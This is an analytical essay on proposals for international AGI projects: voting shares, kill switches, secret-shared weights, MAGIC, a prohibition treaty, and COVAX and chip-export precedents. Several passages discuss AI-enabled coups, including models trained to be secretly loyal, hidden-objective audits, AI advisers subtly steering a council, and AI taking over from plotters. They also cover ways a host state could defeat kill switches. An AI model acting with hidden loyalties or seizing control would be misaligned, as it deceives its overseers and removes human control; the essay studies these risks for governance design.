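| Other eight founders | 15.0 | 19.2 | 22.1 |
| Reserve for countries in good standing | 10.0 | 12.8 | 0 |
| Countries that bought shares | 23.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

The same thing could happen before any company bought a share. The project would sell the 23 points in stages, and if unsold shares carry no votes, only 77 points would vote on the first day. The United States would have 67.5 per cent of them. Under the draft treaty, it could make even major decisions alone, including amending the treaty, until other countries had bought more than one point. Early decisions, such as which company would build the AI, might well be the most important. Drafters could avoid this by fixing the American vote at 52 per cent or by using a cap like Intelsat's.

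Countries outside the group of founders would have very little say. If all 193 UN members were in good standing and shared in the reserve, a country of 230 million people, about the population of Nigeria, would get roughly 0.2 per cent in total. Of that, 0.03 percentage points would come from the half of the reserve split equally among countries and 0.14 from the half split by population. The 54 African countries together would get a little over 2 per cent.

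A seat on the board requires more than 1 per cent of the investment in the project. Even if shares from the reserve counted towards that, India would get only about 0.9 per cent. Nigeria could buy a seat, but MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade, and 1 per cent of that is ten billion dollars. Intelsat let small members pool their shares or form regional groups to qualify for a seat, and MacAskill's plan could adopt the same rule. Poorer countries could then find out what the project was doing and object, though the founders could still outvote them.

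### Why only democracies, and why these ones

In *AGI and World Government* (Forethought, 2026), MacAskill defends the restricted membership. He assumes that the first AGI project might become a world government in practice, and recommends that a coalition of democracies run it in that case, rather than a single country or a global democracy. He gives three arguments, starting with the least controversial.

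One objection to a global democracy is that the United States would probably refuse to join, because it would have to give up a great deal of power, and would build AGI alone. Intelsat's history supports this, since American officials kept developing countries out of the first negotiations for much the same reason.

The essay also argues that including everyone would add less than it seems to. Going from one ruler to a government that represents a hundred million people multiplies the number represented by a hundred million, while going from there to the whole world multiplies it by less than a hundred. It adds that animals, digital minds and future generations would have no vote in either case. But counting in multiples makes almost any exclusion look small once a few hundred million people are included. The nine founders have about 9 per cent of the world's population, so the plan leaves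 out more than seven billion people. The argument also relies on a wide range of moral views being represented, and nine rich countries, five of them mainly English-speaking, probably have a narrower range than one would expect from their population.

The essay's most controversial argument is that a global democracy might be more likely to choose authoritarian rule. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people approved of military rule or an unchecked strong leader for their own country. The figure was 31 per cent in the eight countries the essay considers most likely to join an AGI project, which are all the founders in MacAskill's plan except New Zealand.

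Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024) covers the same subject as these figures, but it reports a median of 31 per cent across all 24 countries, less than half of Forethought's 64 per cent. Forethought probably weighted countries by population. India has about two-fifths of the people in the 24 countries, and 85 per cent of Indians approved of at least one of the two systems, so India alone would account for about 35 of the 64 points. Weighting by population is reasonable for a body in which every person has one vote, but it makes the result depend heavily on India, and the survey did not include China.

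People can also approve of a strong leader without wanting to abolish democracy. When Pew asked people what would improve democracy in their country, hardly anyone proposed replacing it, and the share reached 1 per cent only in Greece, Israel and Spain. The question was also about national government, and people who would trust a strong leader at home may not want a foreign one in charge of the world.

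Surveys about world government are more encouraging. In *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, Ghassim and Pauli asked more than 42,000 people in 17 countries about different versions of world government. A majority rejected it only when the survey left its form unspecified and gave each country equal weight. EJIL: Talk!'s *New Oxford/Dublin research* reports large majorities in various countries, North and South, for a democratic world government to deal with global problems such as climate change. The surveys were not about AI, and the answers had no consequences for respondents, but the results are still evidence against the assumption that people outside the rich democracies would vote for an authoritarian world government.

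*Thoughts on AGI and world government*, another version of the same essay, gives a different argument for a coalition in its notes, based on a simple model. In the model, a democratic country has a 20 per cent chance of being led by someone with authoritarian ambitions. If one leader controls the project, the risk of an attempt to make it autocratic is 20 per cent. If several leaders would have to cooperate, the risk is 0.2 raised to the power of the number of leaders, so with four it is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent.

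This is a good argument for requiring several governments to agree, but the voting rules in MacAskill's plan undermine it. Ordinary decisions need only one government's agreement, so the risk stays at 20 per cent. It falls sharply only for major decisions, and only if the treaty includes the founders' rule. The model also treats the countries as independent, although authoritarian movements often spread. If there were a 5 per cent chance of a crisis that pushed all the democracies towards authoritarian rule, the total risk could not fall below 5 per cent however many joined.

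The arguments for democracy don't really explain the choice of founders either. MacAskill chose the nine countries for their existing intelligence ties and their role in making chips. Taiwan is a democracy and matters more to chip production than most of them, but he leaves it out for diplomatic reasons. He could invite Brazil or South Africa without giving any power to a dictatorship. A Brazilian official might reasonably conclude that her country's lack of chip factories mattered more than its democracy.

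MacAskill concedes much of this, calling the membership "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". But he argues that the plan may be the only feasible way to give anyone outside the United States a meaningful say over AGI. If the alternative is a purely American project, even Nigeria might prefer his plan, provided the promised benefits arrived. Nigeria's government could still ask why needing American consent means that every other feature of the plan must follow what Washington is likely to want.

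He could also answer that Intelsat started small and unfair, then improved. This is the best historical support for his approach, but it depends on why the United States agreed to the change. In 1971 it expected its share of satellite use to fall, whereas a country that hosts a working superintelligence might expect its lead to grow. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if its dominance is increasing. Under the draft treaty, the United States could have had AGI on its territory for five years before it had to agree to permanent rules. The draft does not say what would happen if talks on those rules failed.

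One remedy would be to write the fallback into the treaty at the start. For example, the American vote could drop automatically to 40 per cent if the members missed the deadline for agreeing on permanent rules. The United States would then have a reason to finish the negotiations, whereas in 1971 it could have kept its majority by doing nothing. But the rule would restrain the United States only if the other founders could enforce it, which is why MacAskill adds technical safeguards.

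### Would kill switches stop a seizure?

Suppose the project has just built AGI, and an American president sends troops to seize the data centres in the United States. MacAskill's kill switches are meant for this case. The other founders would notice and shut down the chips, leaving the president with useless hardware.

If the switch depends on a message from abroad, soldiers could cut the cables before anyone sent it. A better design would make each chip stop unless it received a fresh code from the other founders, say every hour, so that cutting the cables would shut it down. The host could still try to remove this mechanism in advance, since its companies would probably design most of the chips and its technicians would maintain them. The other founders could send inspectors to check the chips, but the AGI might help the host find a way around the mechanism.

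Even a kill switch that worked perfectly would stop only the project's own chips. Anyone who had copied the weights could run them elsewhere, and the president could use the data centres of American companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The United States would then still have AGI, and the kill switches would have destroyed expensive hardware that belonged partly to the other founders.

The second safeguard, splitting the weights, is meant to prevent such a copy. A standard method is secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. For example, to let any two of three people recover the secret number 7, we could give each person a different point on the line y = 7 + 3x, such as (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Two people can draw the line through their points and see that it reaches 7 at x = 0. One person learns nothing about the secret, because a line through a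 single point can reach any value at x = 0.

MacAskill's plan would require six of the nine founders to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. The secret would be the decryption key, and the same method would work with a curve that takes six points to determine. Five founders who pooled their shares would learn nothing about the key.

This protects a model in storage but not one in use. To run the model, the chips need the weights in a form they can calculate with. Some chips can keep data encrypted in memory and decrypt it only inside the processor, which makes theft harder. But a government that held the chips could open them, measure them and try repeatedly to extract the weights, with help from the country's best engineers. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, so working copies of the model would presumably be there all the time.

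The founders could go further and never put the whole model in one country. A large model processes data in a series of layers, and they could keep the first half of the layers in Virginia and the second half in Amsterdam. The model produces text one small piece at a time, and each piece would require a round trip across the Atlantic of at least 60 milliseconds, which would limit a single conversation to about 16 pieces a second. The project could run many conversations at once to make up for this, but training across an ocean would be much harder because the two sites would have to exchange far more data. Engineers at the American site could also record everything it sent to Amsterdam and everything it got back, and with enough records and computing power they might train replacements for the missing layers.

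The other leaders might also not dare to use a kill switch. They would be destroying property worth perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars and confronting the country that most of them rely on for their defence. Germany, Japan and South Korea host American troops. An American president might reasonably bet that the other leaders would protest and negotiate instead. They would have even more to fear from making an enemy of the United States if it had a superintelligence by then.

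Someone could also use a kill switch by mistake or as blackmail. Suppose that each of the nine founders has a 1 per cent chance of doing so in any year, independently of the others. If one founder can shut everything down, the yearly chance of a wrongful shutdown is 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 8.6 per cent. If two founders have to act together, it falls to about 0.3 per cent. Requiring two would make a seizure only slightly easier, because the United States would have to intimidate seven of the other eight founders instead of all eight. Requiring two therefore seems better than giving each leader a switch that works alone.

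The rule for decrypting the weights may deter a seizure more than the switches do, although MacAskill does not make this argument. If the United States took the data centres on its territory, the other eight founders would still have eight parts of the key and need only six. They could decrypt the model and run it on the half of the computing power that is outside the United States. The president would not control the AI alone, and would have turned eight allies into rivals that also had it. The consultants who planned the Atomic Development Authority in 1946 proposed spreading its plants among countries for the same reason. The deterrent would be weaker if the American copy could quickly improve itself, because even a few weeks' lead might then be decisive. The eight would also need chips that worked without American software or codes.

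The United States might object to this rule more than to any other, since the other eight founders could also use it to run the AGI without American consent even if there had been no seizure. Raising the threshold to nine would give every founder a veto, but it would also leave the eight unable to run the AGI if the United States defected. No threshold protects the allies from the United States without giving them some power over it.

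None of these safeguards would help much against a slower seizure. The project's engineers would mostly work for American companies under American law. Congress could order those companies to give the government priority, or officials could quietly ask them for a copy of the weights. The United States could also use its majority on ordinary decisions to appoint the people responsible for raising the alarm. The other founders might never be able to tell when a seizure had begun, so they might not know when to use a kill switch.

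The other founders have some leverage that does not depend on switches. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands could block their sale to the United States. This would be a serious threat during the negotiations and while the project was still buying hardware. Once the project had enough chips, blocking sales would work too slowly, as MacAskill and Hadshar recognise. Intelsat's European members gained real independence with the Ariane rocket, which let them launch satellites without asking Washington. The equivalent for the eight founders would be data centres they could run themselves and engineers who knew how to train the model, and they would need both before the project built AGI.

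## The proposed AGI consortium: could the body itself take power?

MacAskill designed his kill switches and divided keys to protect the other founders from the United States. They would offer less protection if the project's own leaders, staff or AI systems turned against all the members at once, which would be usurpation rather than capture by a state. That risk is greatest in a 2023 plan that would give one institution a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI.

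### A monopoly without voting rules

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a research institution that would be the only place in the world where anyone could lawfully develop advanced AI. It would design systems to be safe from the start instead of adding safeguards later, and it would be one of the most secure facilities on Earth. All member countries would support it and share the benefits.

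To enforce the monopoly, member states would make cloud-computing companies refuse any training run above a set limit. The proposal suggests 10²⁴ calculations; MacAskill's limit is a thousand times higher. Members would also use export controls to keep AI chips and chipmaking equipment from countries that stayed out or broke the rules. AI for narrow tasks, such as reading medical scans or detecting fraud, could continue everywhere.

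Researchers at the facility would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, and look for designs that people could understand and limit. They would build more capable models only after proving the existing ones safe. They would work in separate compartments, accept monitoring of their private lives and sign secrecy agreements backed by the threat of prison. Every country could join the ban and share in discoveries such as new medicines, but only a small group of vetted scientists would see the most advanced research.

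Hausenloy and colleagues leave political feasibility aside. They also propose no voting rules and do not say who would appoint the director or decide what the AI should obey. Their security measures are meant to stop spies, thieves and accidental leaks, but some of them, such as compartmentalization and secrecy agreements, would also help a dishonest director hide things from the member states.

No government has adopted the plan. A month later Miotti co-wrote *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which drafts a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. ControlAI, which he leads, published a longer plan in 2024 that would ban superintelligence for twenty years and create a joint international laboratory. The ban has since gained more support than the laboratory. Scher and colleagues report that tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025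 that called for a prohibition on superintelligence but not for a joint project. MacAskill's 2026 plan again proposes a monopoly, but one with shareholders, votes and only nine founders.

### From research project to world government

In *AGI and World Government*, the Forethought essay that also defends restricted membership, MacAskill and Hadshar argue that the first project to build AGI might end up governing the world even if nobody had planned it. Their argument has five steps:

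1. Engineers can make an AGI follow the goals its developers choose.
2. The project's governing board chooses those goals, and has the last word when they are unclear or need changing. It therefore controls the AGI and any later systems that the AGI builds.
3. The AGI speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence soon follows. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion.
4. Superintelligence gives the project a decisive strategic advantage. It could automate almost the whole economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other powers and sabotage their AI projects.
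5. Nobody outside the project stops it in time.

The board would then decide what happened to everyone else. It could publish the model weights or hand them to political leaders, but nobody could force it to do either.

People dispute most of these steps. Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to control a superintelligence. If they are right, the AI might end up ruling the world instead of the board.

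The intelligence explosion is probably the most contested step. MacAskill and Hadshar say that it would have to be fast, long-lasting and concentrated in one project, and that nobody yet knows whether it would be. The faster AI capability grows, the more a lead matters. A project six months ahead of its nearest rival would be about 1.4 times as capable if capability, on some measure, doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, accepts that the explosion may never come, or may end soon enough for others to catch up.

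Other countries might also stop the project by threatening war or withholding equipment for making chips. MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely kind of project to become a world government, because its own government could watch it and take it over. A coalition of states would be harder to stop than a single country, because it would have more military power, could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer powerful adversaries outside to intervene if its internal checks failed. MacAskill and Hadshar still prefer a coalition as a guard against one government turning authoritarian.

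MAGIC would have no lawful rivals, so its treaty would create the concentration that the argument depends on. But its researchers would increase capabilities slowly and stop when they could not prove a system safe, which would make an explosion less likely as long as the people in charge kept to the plan.

### Taking power without followers

Stead and Hobbs argue that loyal AI systems could replace the people whose refusal to obey has always limited rulers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, estimate how large such a workforce might be. By 2030 the largest AI company might have enough chips for 10²³ calculations a second, while estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. The company could then run between a million and ten billion copies of an AI as efficient as the brain. This comparison is very rough, but even a million AI experts working around the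 clock would outnumber the staff of any international organisation.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could help a small group take power. A leader might openly require AI systems to obey him personally, for instance in an army that had replaced soldiers with robots. Someone might train systems to be secretly loyal, so that they passed every test and acted on that loyalty only when they had an opportunity to help seize power. Or a few people might keep the strongest models to themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons and break into computers.

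Most of Davidson and colleagues' examples concern national coups, and a president who stages one already commands soldiers. An international organisation has no army and needs national governments to carry out its decisions. To seize power, the director of a consortium would have to build weapons in secret, take over other countries' military systems or persuade their governments to give way. Davidson and colleagues point out that a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country because the rest of the army did not intervene. This is weaker evidence that a small force could take over the world, because dozens of armies have separate commanders and strong reasons to resist.

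A monopoly could remove much of this obstacle. If MAGIC were the only lawful source of advanced AI, its members' armies, ministries and banks might all run on its models, and a single hidden loyalty could compromise all of these institutions. Davidson and colleagues recommend that armed forces get their AI from several independent developers, so that no one developer could subvert enough systems to stage a coup, but under MAGIC there would be only one developer.

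Hidden loyalties are technically possible. Researchers have trained models that behave well until a trigger appears, then act differently. In a 2025 experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. The teams that could examine the training data succeeded, but a team that could only question the model failed. MAGIC's auditors would therefore need deep access. They would also need to know as much as its engineers about how to hide a loyalty, and a ban on advanced work elsewhere would make such people scarce. Hausenloy and colleagues mention a possible network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. These laboratories could audit one another, which seems well worth some loss of secrecy.

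### The director, the board, the staff or the AI

Today a director who wanted the AI to obey him over the board would need help from engineers, some of whom might refuse or tell others. Once AI systems did most of the research, he could ask them to build this loyalty into their successors. Davidson and colleagues therefore want different teams of people to control different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work. One team might write the rules for the model's behaviour, another might turn them into training data, and a third might run the training. They also want several people to approve any access to a model without its safeguards, even for senior executives.

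None of this would stop the board from taking power without breaking a rule. It might vote to extend its own term, put off the permanent arrangements it had promised and tell the AI to treat the board's decisions as final. Auditors would find no hidden loyalty, because the AI would be doing what its published rules required. The founding treaty could guard against this by requiring a separate assembly of all members to approve any change in what the AI obeys.

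A single member might also try to gain control of the board through the voting rules. MacAskill and Hadshar want each country to have a fixed share of the votes, because after AGI a country might increase its population very quickly, with digital citizens or children raised by robots. If votes followed population, the fastest-growing country could gain control of the board. They concede that fixed shares might eventually match actual populations very badly. The IMF's outdated quotas are a milder version of this problem.

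A few engineers might instead make the model secretly loyal to themselves or copy its weights. MAGIC's compartments would make this harder for any one engineer to do alone, but also harder for colleagues to notice. Someone who did notice might fear prison for reporting it. The treaty could give staff a protected way to contact member governments, and should explicitly exempt evidence of a seizure of power from the secrecy agreements.

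Finally, the AI might pursue aims that nobody had given it. A reply in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a human attempt at a coup would make this much easier, because the plotters would have to trust the AI with power and could not easily use other people to control it. Davidson and colleagues likewise expect that some coups would succeed at first, but that the AI would then take over from the plotters.

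A takeover by the board needs the least new technology, because it requires an obedient AI but no secret tampering. It would also be the hardest to call illegal. The evidence for all four dangers consists of laboratory demonstrations and reasoning about incentives.

### How a court gained power without force

There are more historical precedents for an international body expanding its power slowly. In 1957 six countries signed the treaty that founded the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, and gave the European Court of Justice the job of interpreting it. The treaty did not say that private citizens could enforce it in national courts, or that it overrode national laws. The Court established both principles within seven years.

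The first case concerned Van Gend en Loos, a Dutch transport company that imported a chemical from West Germany. The Netherlands charged it 8 per cent duty instead of 3, although the treaty banned increases. Three of the six governments argued that the company could not rely on the treaty. In 1963 the Court ruled that it could, because the members had created a "new legal order" that gave rights to individuals as well as duties to states.

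The second case began when Flaminio Costa, a Milan lawyer, refused to pay a small electricity bill in protest at the nationalisation of the industry. Italy's constitutional court had just held that a later Italian law prevailed over the treaty. In 1964 the European Court ruled that the treaty prevailed, reasoning that it would mean little if each country could override it with a new law. But Italy kept its nationalised electricity company, which probably made the principle easier to accept.

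The European Court of Justice had no police and could not strike down a national law. It relied on national judges, who paused a case, asked the Court what European law meant and then gave the judgment themselves, so a government that ignored the result would be defying its own courts. The political scientist Karen Alter argues that lower courts had their own reason to cooperate, because European law let them set aside statutes and get around higher courts. Companies kept bringing cases because they could win. Governments that disliked a ruling could reverse it only by amending the treaty, which required every member to agree.

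Even so, national courts took decades to accept this. France's highest administrative court held out until 1989, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court never agreed that the European Court had the final say on the limits of European power. On 5 May 2020 the German judges ruled, by seven votes to one, that the European Court had exceeded its authority when it approved the European Central Bank's huge bond-buying programme without properly checking whether the programme was proportionate. They gave the European Central Bank three months to justify the programme. If it didn't, Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part.

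The European Central Bank supplied documents, the German parliament accepted them and the purchases continued. The European Commission, the EU's executive, began legal proceedings against Germany in 2021 and dropped them that December, after the German government affirmed that EU law took precedence. In October 2021, Poland's constitutional court, which many lawyers considered to be under government control, had rejected parts of EU law. A member state can use the same kind of resistance to restrain an overreaching court or to escape a legitimate one.

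The Court's judges gained powers that several governments had opposed, but I would not call this usurpation. The treaty gave them the job of interpreting it, and the member states later signed several more treaties without reversing the rulings. In 2007 they even attached a declaration to one of those treaties recalling that EU law has primacy.

An AI body could grow in a similar way while honestly doing its job. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability to about a third each year. To hold capability at the same level, MAGIC would have to lower its limit at the same rate. After ten years, a limit of 10²⁴ calculations would have fallen to about 1.7 × 10¹⁹. A single H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, could do that many in about five hours at full speed. The body would begin by supervising large data centres and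 end up supervising small offices, and each year's cut would look reasonable. As in Europe, some people inside each country would welcome this, such as regulators who gained new powers or companies that wanted a competitor's model banned.

The members could resist this kind of growth by refusing to enforce a new limit, much as Germany's judges challenged the European Court after more than fifty years. If a body with superintelligence suddenly seized power, the members would have no later chance to resist. The Court's history is therefore good evidence that slow expansion happens, but hardly any evidence about whether a sudden seizure would happen.

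Slow growth in influence could also make a sudden seizure possible. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, an American company gets three of the nine seats on a government AI council and supplies the council's AI advisers. The advisers draft most of the proposals and assess the options, always slightly in the company's favour. By 2035 the company's executives could seize control of the council, but they no longer need to. The same could happen to a consortium's board if it relied on the consortium's own models for advice.

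### Caplan's warning and the singleton

The economist Bryan Caplan raised the general worry long before anyone proposed an AI consortium. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), he estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He put the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25 per cent if it fell to one.

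According to Caplan, as described in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, past totalitarian regimes have mostly ended in foreign defeat or changed course under a new leader. A world government would have no foreign enemies to defeat it. Davidson and colleagues add that AI might preserve a regime's aims indefinitely, in which case a new leader would not change them. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that people under such a government could not escape bad policies by moving abroad.

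Caplan called his figures guesswork. His 25 per cent covers every route to a single world government, including conquest by a dictator, which would be much more likely to lead to totalitarianism than a treaty among democracies. The figure is therefore probably too high for a consortium with working checks, though it may be about right for one that had just escaped them.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) uses a more neutral term, "singleton", for a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the highest level can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A singleton might be a dictatorship, a democratic world government or an AI. If MAGIC built superintelligence and kept its monopoly, it could become a singleton without anyone staging a coup.

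Defenders of global government reply that its absence is dangerous too. Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, accused people who study catastrophes of a libertarian bias and said that "there are also risks of anarchy". One writer on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy shares Caplan's fear but guesses that a world government would have far less than a 50 per cent chance of turning totalitarian within a century or two of being established. The writer still considers that risk a serious reason for caution.

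Caplan's advice also depends on how dangerous the original threats are. On his blog at Econlib (2008), he feared that "overblown doomsday worries" would become the excuse for world government, and he doubted that AI threatened his readers more than air travel did. Scher and colleagues use a 10 per cent risk of extinction. Suppose a consortium removed that risk entirely, and a world government would have Caplan's 25 per cent chance of becoming totalitarian. If the two outcomes were equally bad, the consortium would be worth having as long as its chance of becoming a world government was below 40 per cent. Caplan suggests that totalitarianism without end might be worse than extinction, which would lower that threshold. Someone who thought AI no more dangerous than flying would accept almost no risk of world government to prevent the danger from AI.

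### Leaving AGI to companies with many owners

Two other plans try to avoid creating such a powerful institution. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) would leave development to companies whose shares people and governments worldwide could buy. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would forbid superintelligence until it was safe to build. The plans differ greatly in what someone could seize.

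| Plan | What someone could seize | Who could still resist |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The only advanced AI, and most of the people who understand it | Member governments with no comparable AI |
| Open Global Investment, several companies | One of several advanced AIs | Rival companies, shareholders and the host government |
| Open Global Investment, one company | The leading AI, perhaps the only one | Shareholders and the host government |
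| The 2025 draft prohibition | Older models, chips, and records of where the chips are | The United States and China, each with its own inspectors and a veto |

Under Bostrom's plan, the host country, probably the United States, would regulate the AI companies but promise not to nationalise them. The companies and the government would each have a kind of veto over the other. Foreign governments could buy shares, perhaps up to 20 per cent per country. They might also hold keys that could shut down the data centres if enough governments agreed. Bostrom argues that property law is older and better tested than any new treaty organisation, and that the plan could start at once because AI companies already resemble what it proposes.

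He also argues that it would be fairer than a national project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. Bostrom puts it at about 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shares, and at 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else. But these figures describe ownership, and votes could be distributed much less equally. Bostrom illustrates his plan with three classes of share that carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes. If the founders held one share in every hundred, each with 1,000 votes, and all other shares had one vote each, the founders would have 1,000 of every 1,099 votes, or 91 per cent.

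MacAskill and Hadshar's more basic objection is that company boards were not designed to govern political power, and a chief executive with a loyal AGI could outwit the board or ignore it. The best protection in Bostrom's plan is having several companies with similar AI, because together they could limit what any one of them did. But he leaves open whether there should be several or just one, because a single company with a long lead could pause for safety, while competitors might feel they had to race. If the government closed or merged the others, the plan would create a monopoly much like MAGIC's, with a chief executive in charge.

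### Forbidding superintelligence instead of building it

The 2025 draft agreement would leave less to seize than any of the other plans. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, the same limit as MAGIC's, but would not create a laboratory that could exceed it. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. States would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make the ban harder to check.

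A council would govern the agreement. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and it would act only by consensus, so either could veto any decision. The council would appoint a director-general for four years, renewable once, and could dismiss them early, though either country could presumably block the dismissal of a director-general who favoured it. Other countries could join discussions if invited, but would have no vote. The draft therefore guards against the body itself seizing power by giving two states control, which makes it easier for a state to capture the body.

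In an emergency, the director-general could immediately change the computing limits or the boundaries of forbidden research for up to thirty days without the council's approval. The draft does not require these changes to make the rules stricter, so the director-general could also loosen them. In thirty days, a data centre with 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed could do about 10²⁶ calculations, a hundred times the normal limit. The director-general would still have to get past the American and Chinese inspectors, but drafters could easily remove the danger by allowing only emergency changes that tighten the rules.

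Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the agreement, which would centralise AI infrastructure and track researchers. A government might, for example, call a critic's work forbidden research. Scher and colleagues argue that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. The comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close and controllable. If it is decades away, governments would start monitoring researchers long before the danger existed.

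The draft also postpones the question of a consortium. One possible condition for lifting the ban is a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution. Governments would then have to decide who ran that project and whom its AI obeyed, but they would have had years to negotiate the rules before anyone had a superintelligence.

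## COVAX and AI chip controls: why promises of access are doubted

Under MacAskill's project and the earlier plan for a consortium, most countries would leave advanced AI to others and accept a share of the benefits. Governments in the Global South have recent experience of such offers. During the pandemic, the international COVAX scheme promised them vaccines but delivered many late. Since 2025, the United States has repeatedly changed its position on who may buy the best AI chips.

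### COVAX and the queue for vaccines

The World Health Organization (WHO) set up COVAX in 2020 with Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, and CEPI, which funds vaccine development. Members would pool their orders, and COVAX would reserve doses from many manufacturers before anyone knew which vaccines worked. It would then share the doses in proportion to population until each member had enough for 20 per cent of its people. Richer members paid for their own doses. Gavi's *COVAX* describes the fund, the Advance Market Commitment, through which donors paid for the poorest economies' doses.

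The pool offered rich countries a kind of insurance, since a country whose chosen vaccine failed could still draw on the others. But members could also buy directly from manufacturers, and the rich ones did so early. Anthony So and Joshua Woo calculated in the *BMJ* that by mid-November 2020 high-income countries, with 14 per cent of the world's population, had reserved 51 per cent of the doses on order. The scheme's partners complained in UNICEF's *Joint COVAX statement on supply forecast for 2021 and early 2022*, issued in September 2021, that wealthy nations had bought much of the early supply while COVAX was still signing up members and raising money.

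By then COVAX had plenty of money. Gavi reported that it had raised more than $10 billion and held legally binding commitments for up to 4.5 billion doses. It had delivered 240 million, about 5 per cent of that number. The contracts entitled COVAX to doses but evidently did not give it high priority for delivery.

India, itself a developing country, caused one of the largest shortfalls. COVAX had planned to rely at first on the Serum Institute of India, but in spring 2021 the Indian government restricted exports to fight a wave of infections at home (Medical Xpress, 2021). The institute resumed deliveries to COVAX only in late November. By about September, an Indian manufacturer had supplied 15 per cent of the doses it had promised, while a separate contract with AstraZeneca had yielded 64 million of 170 million (Airforce Technology, 2021). India had exported tens of millions of doses before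 the halt, and few governments would have kept exporting while their own hospitals ran out of oxygen. That makes the episode more worrying for anyone relying on a promise of access, because a government can break such a promise without acting in bad faith.

Some rich countries also took doses from COVAX. The Associated Press found that in June 2021 COVAX sent Britain, which had ordered several doses per person, about 530,000 doses. That was more than twice what it sent to all of Africa that month.

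*Global COVID vaccine program Covax falls short of its distribution target* (Paton, 2021) attributes COVAX's shrinking forecasts to export bans, direct deals between manufacturers and governments, and trouble scaling up production. COVAX had delivered 500 million doses by November 2021 (Medical Xpress, 2021) and passed a billion in mid-January 2022.

| Date | COVAX's doses |
|---|---|
| Start of 2021 | 2 billion hoped for during the year |
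| June 2021 | 1.9 billion expected by December |
| September 2021 | 1.4 billion expected by December |
| November 2021 | 500 million delivered so far |
| Mid-January 2022 | 1 billion delivered so far |

By the end of 2021, COVAX had delivered less than half of what it had hoped to. According to WHO figures from mid-January 2022, about 67 per cent of people in high-income countries had completed their first course of vaccine, compared with 5 per cent in low-income countries. In September 2021, the WHO's director for Africa, Matshidiso Moeti, blamed hoarding and export bans for choking off the continent's supply. COVAX's deliveries were then expected to cover only 17 per cent of Africa's population by December, according to Global Issues' *Africa faces 470 million COVID-19 vaccine shortfall this year* (2021), while the target was 40 per cent.

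COVAX had nevertheless delivered nearly two billion doses by the time it closed at the end of 2023, including about three-quarters of all the doses that low-income countries received. Gavi estimates that it averted at least 2.7 million deaths in its poorer member economies. That figure comes from a model, and from one of the organisations that ran the scheme, but even a fraction of it would be a large achievement. The delay, however, reduced the number of deaths prevented. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* that, in the first year of vaccination, vaccines would have prevented 45 per cent more deaths in low-income countries if each country had reached COVAX's 20 per cent target.

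### Three tiers of countries

COVAX's partners wanted to deliver vaccines but often could not. The American government decides who may buy AI chips, and its decisions have changed with its own priorities.

On 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule. According to the law firm Steptoe, the rule required licences worldwide for certain advanced chips and model weights and sorted countries into three tiers. The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies, all classed as low-risk. The bottom tier had 25 countries under embargo, most notably China, and all other countries were in the middle. No country in Africa, Latin America or South Asia made the top tier, but wealth did not fully explain the selection. *Trump Rescinds Biden’s AI Diffusion Rule, Huawei Chip Exports Crackdown Remains* (Crouse, 2025) lists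 Switzerland alongside India and Mexico among the countries whose purchases the rule would have capped.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, gave each middle-tier country an allocation of "total processing performance", a measure of how much calculation a chip can do. The standard allocation was 790 million through 2027, and an Nvidia H100 chip scores 15,832, so a country could import

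790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 50,000 H100s.

Elon Musk's company xAI had already put 100,000 of these chips in a single data centre in Memphis. The rule exempted small orders from the limit and allowed American cloud companies that met security standards to place up to 7 per cent of their computing capacity in any one middle-tier country. A middle-tier government could therefore host a large American data centre more easily than it could build its own.

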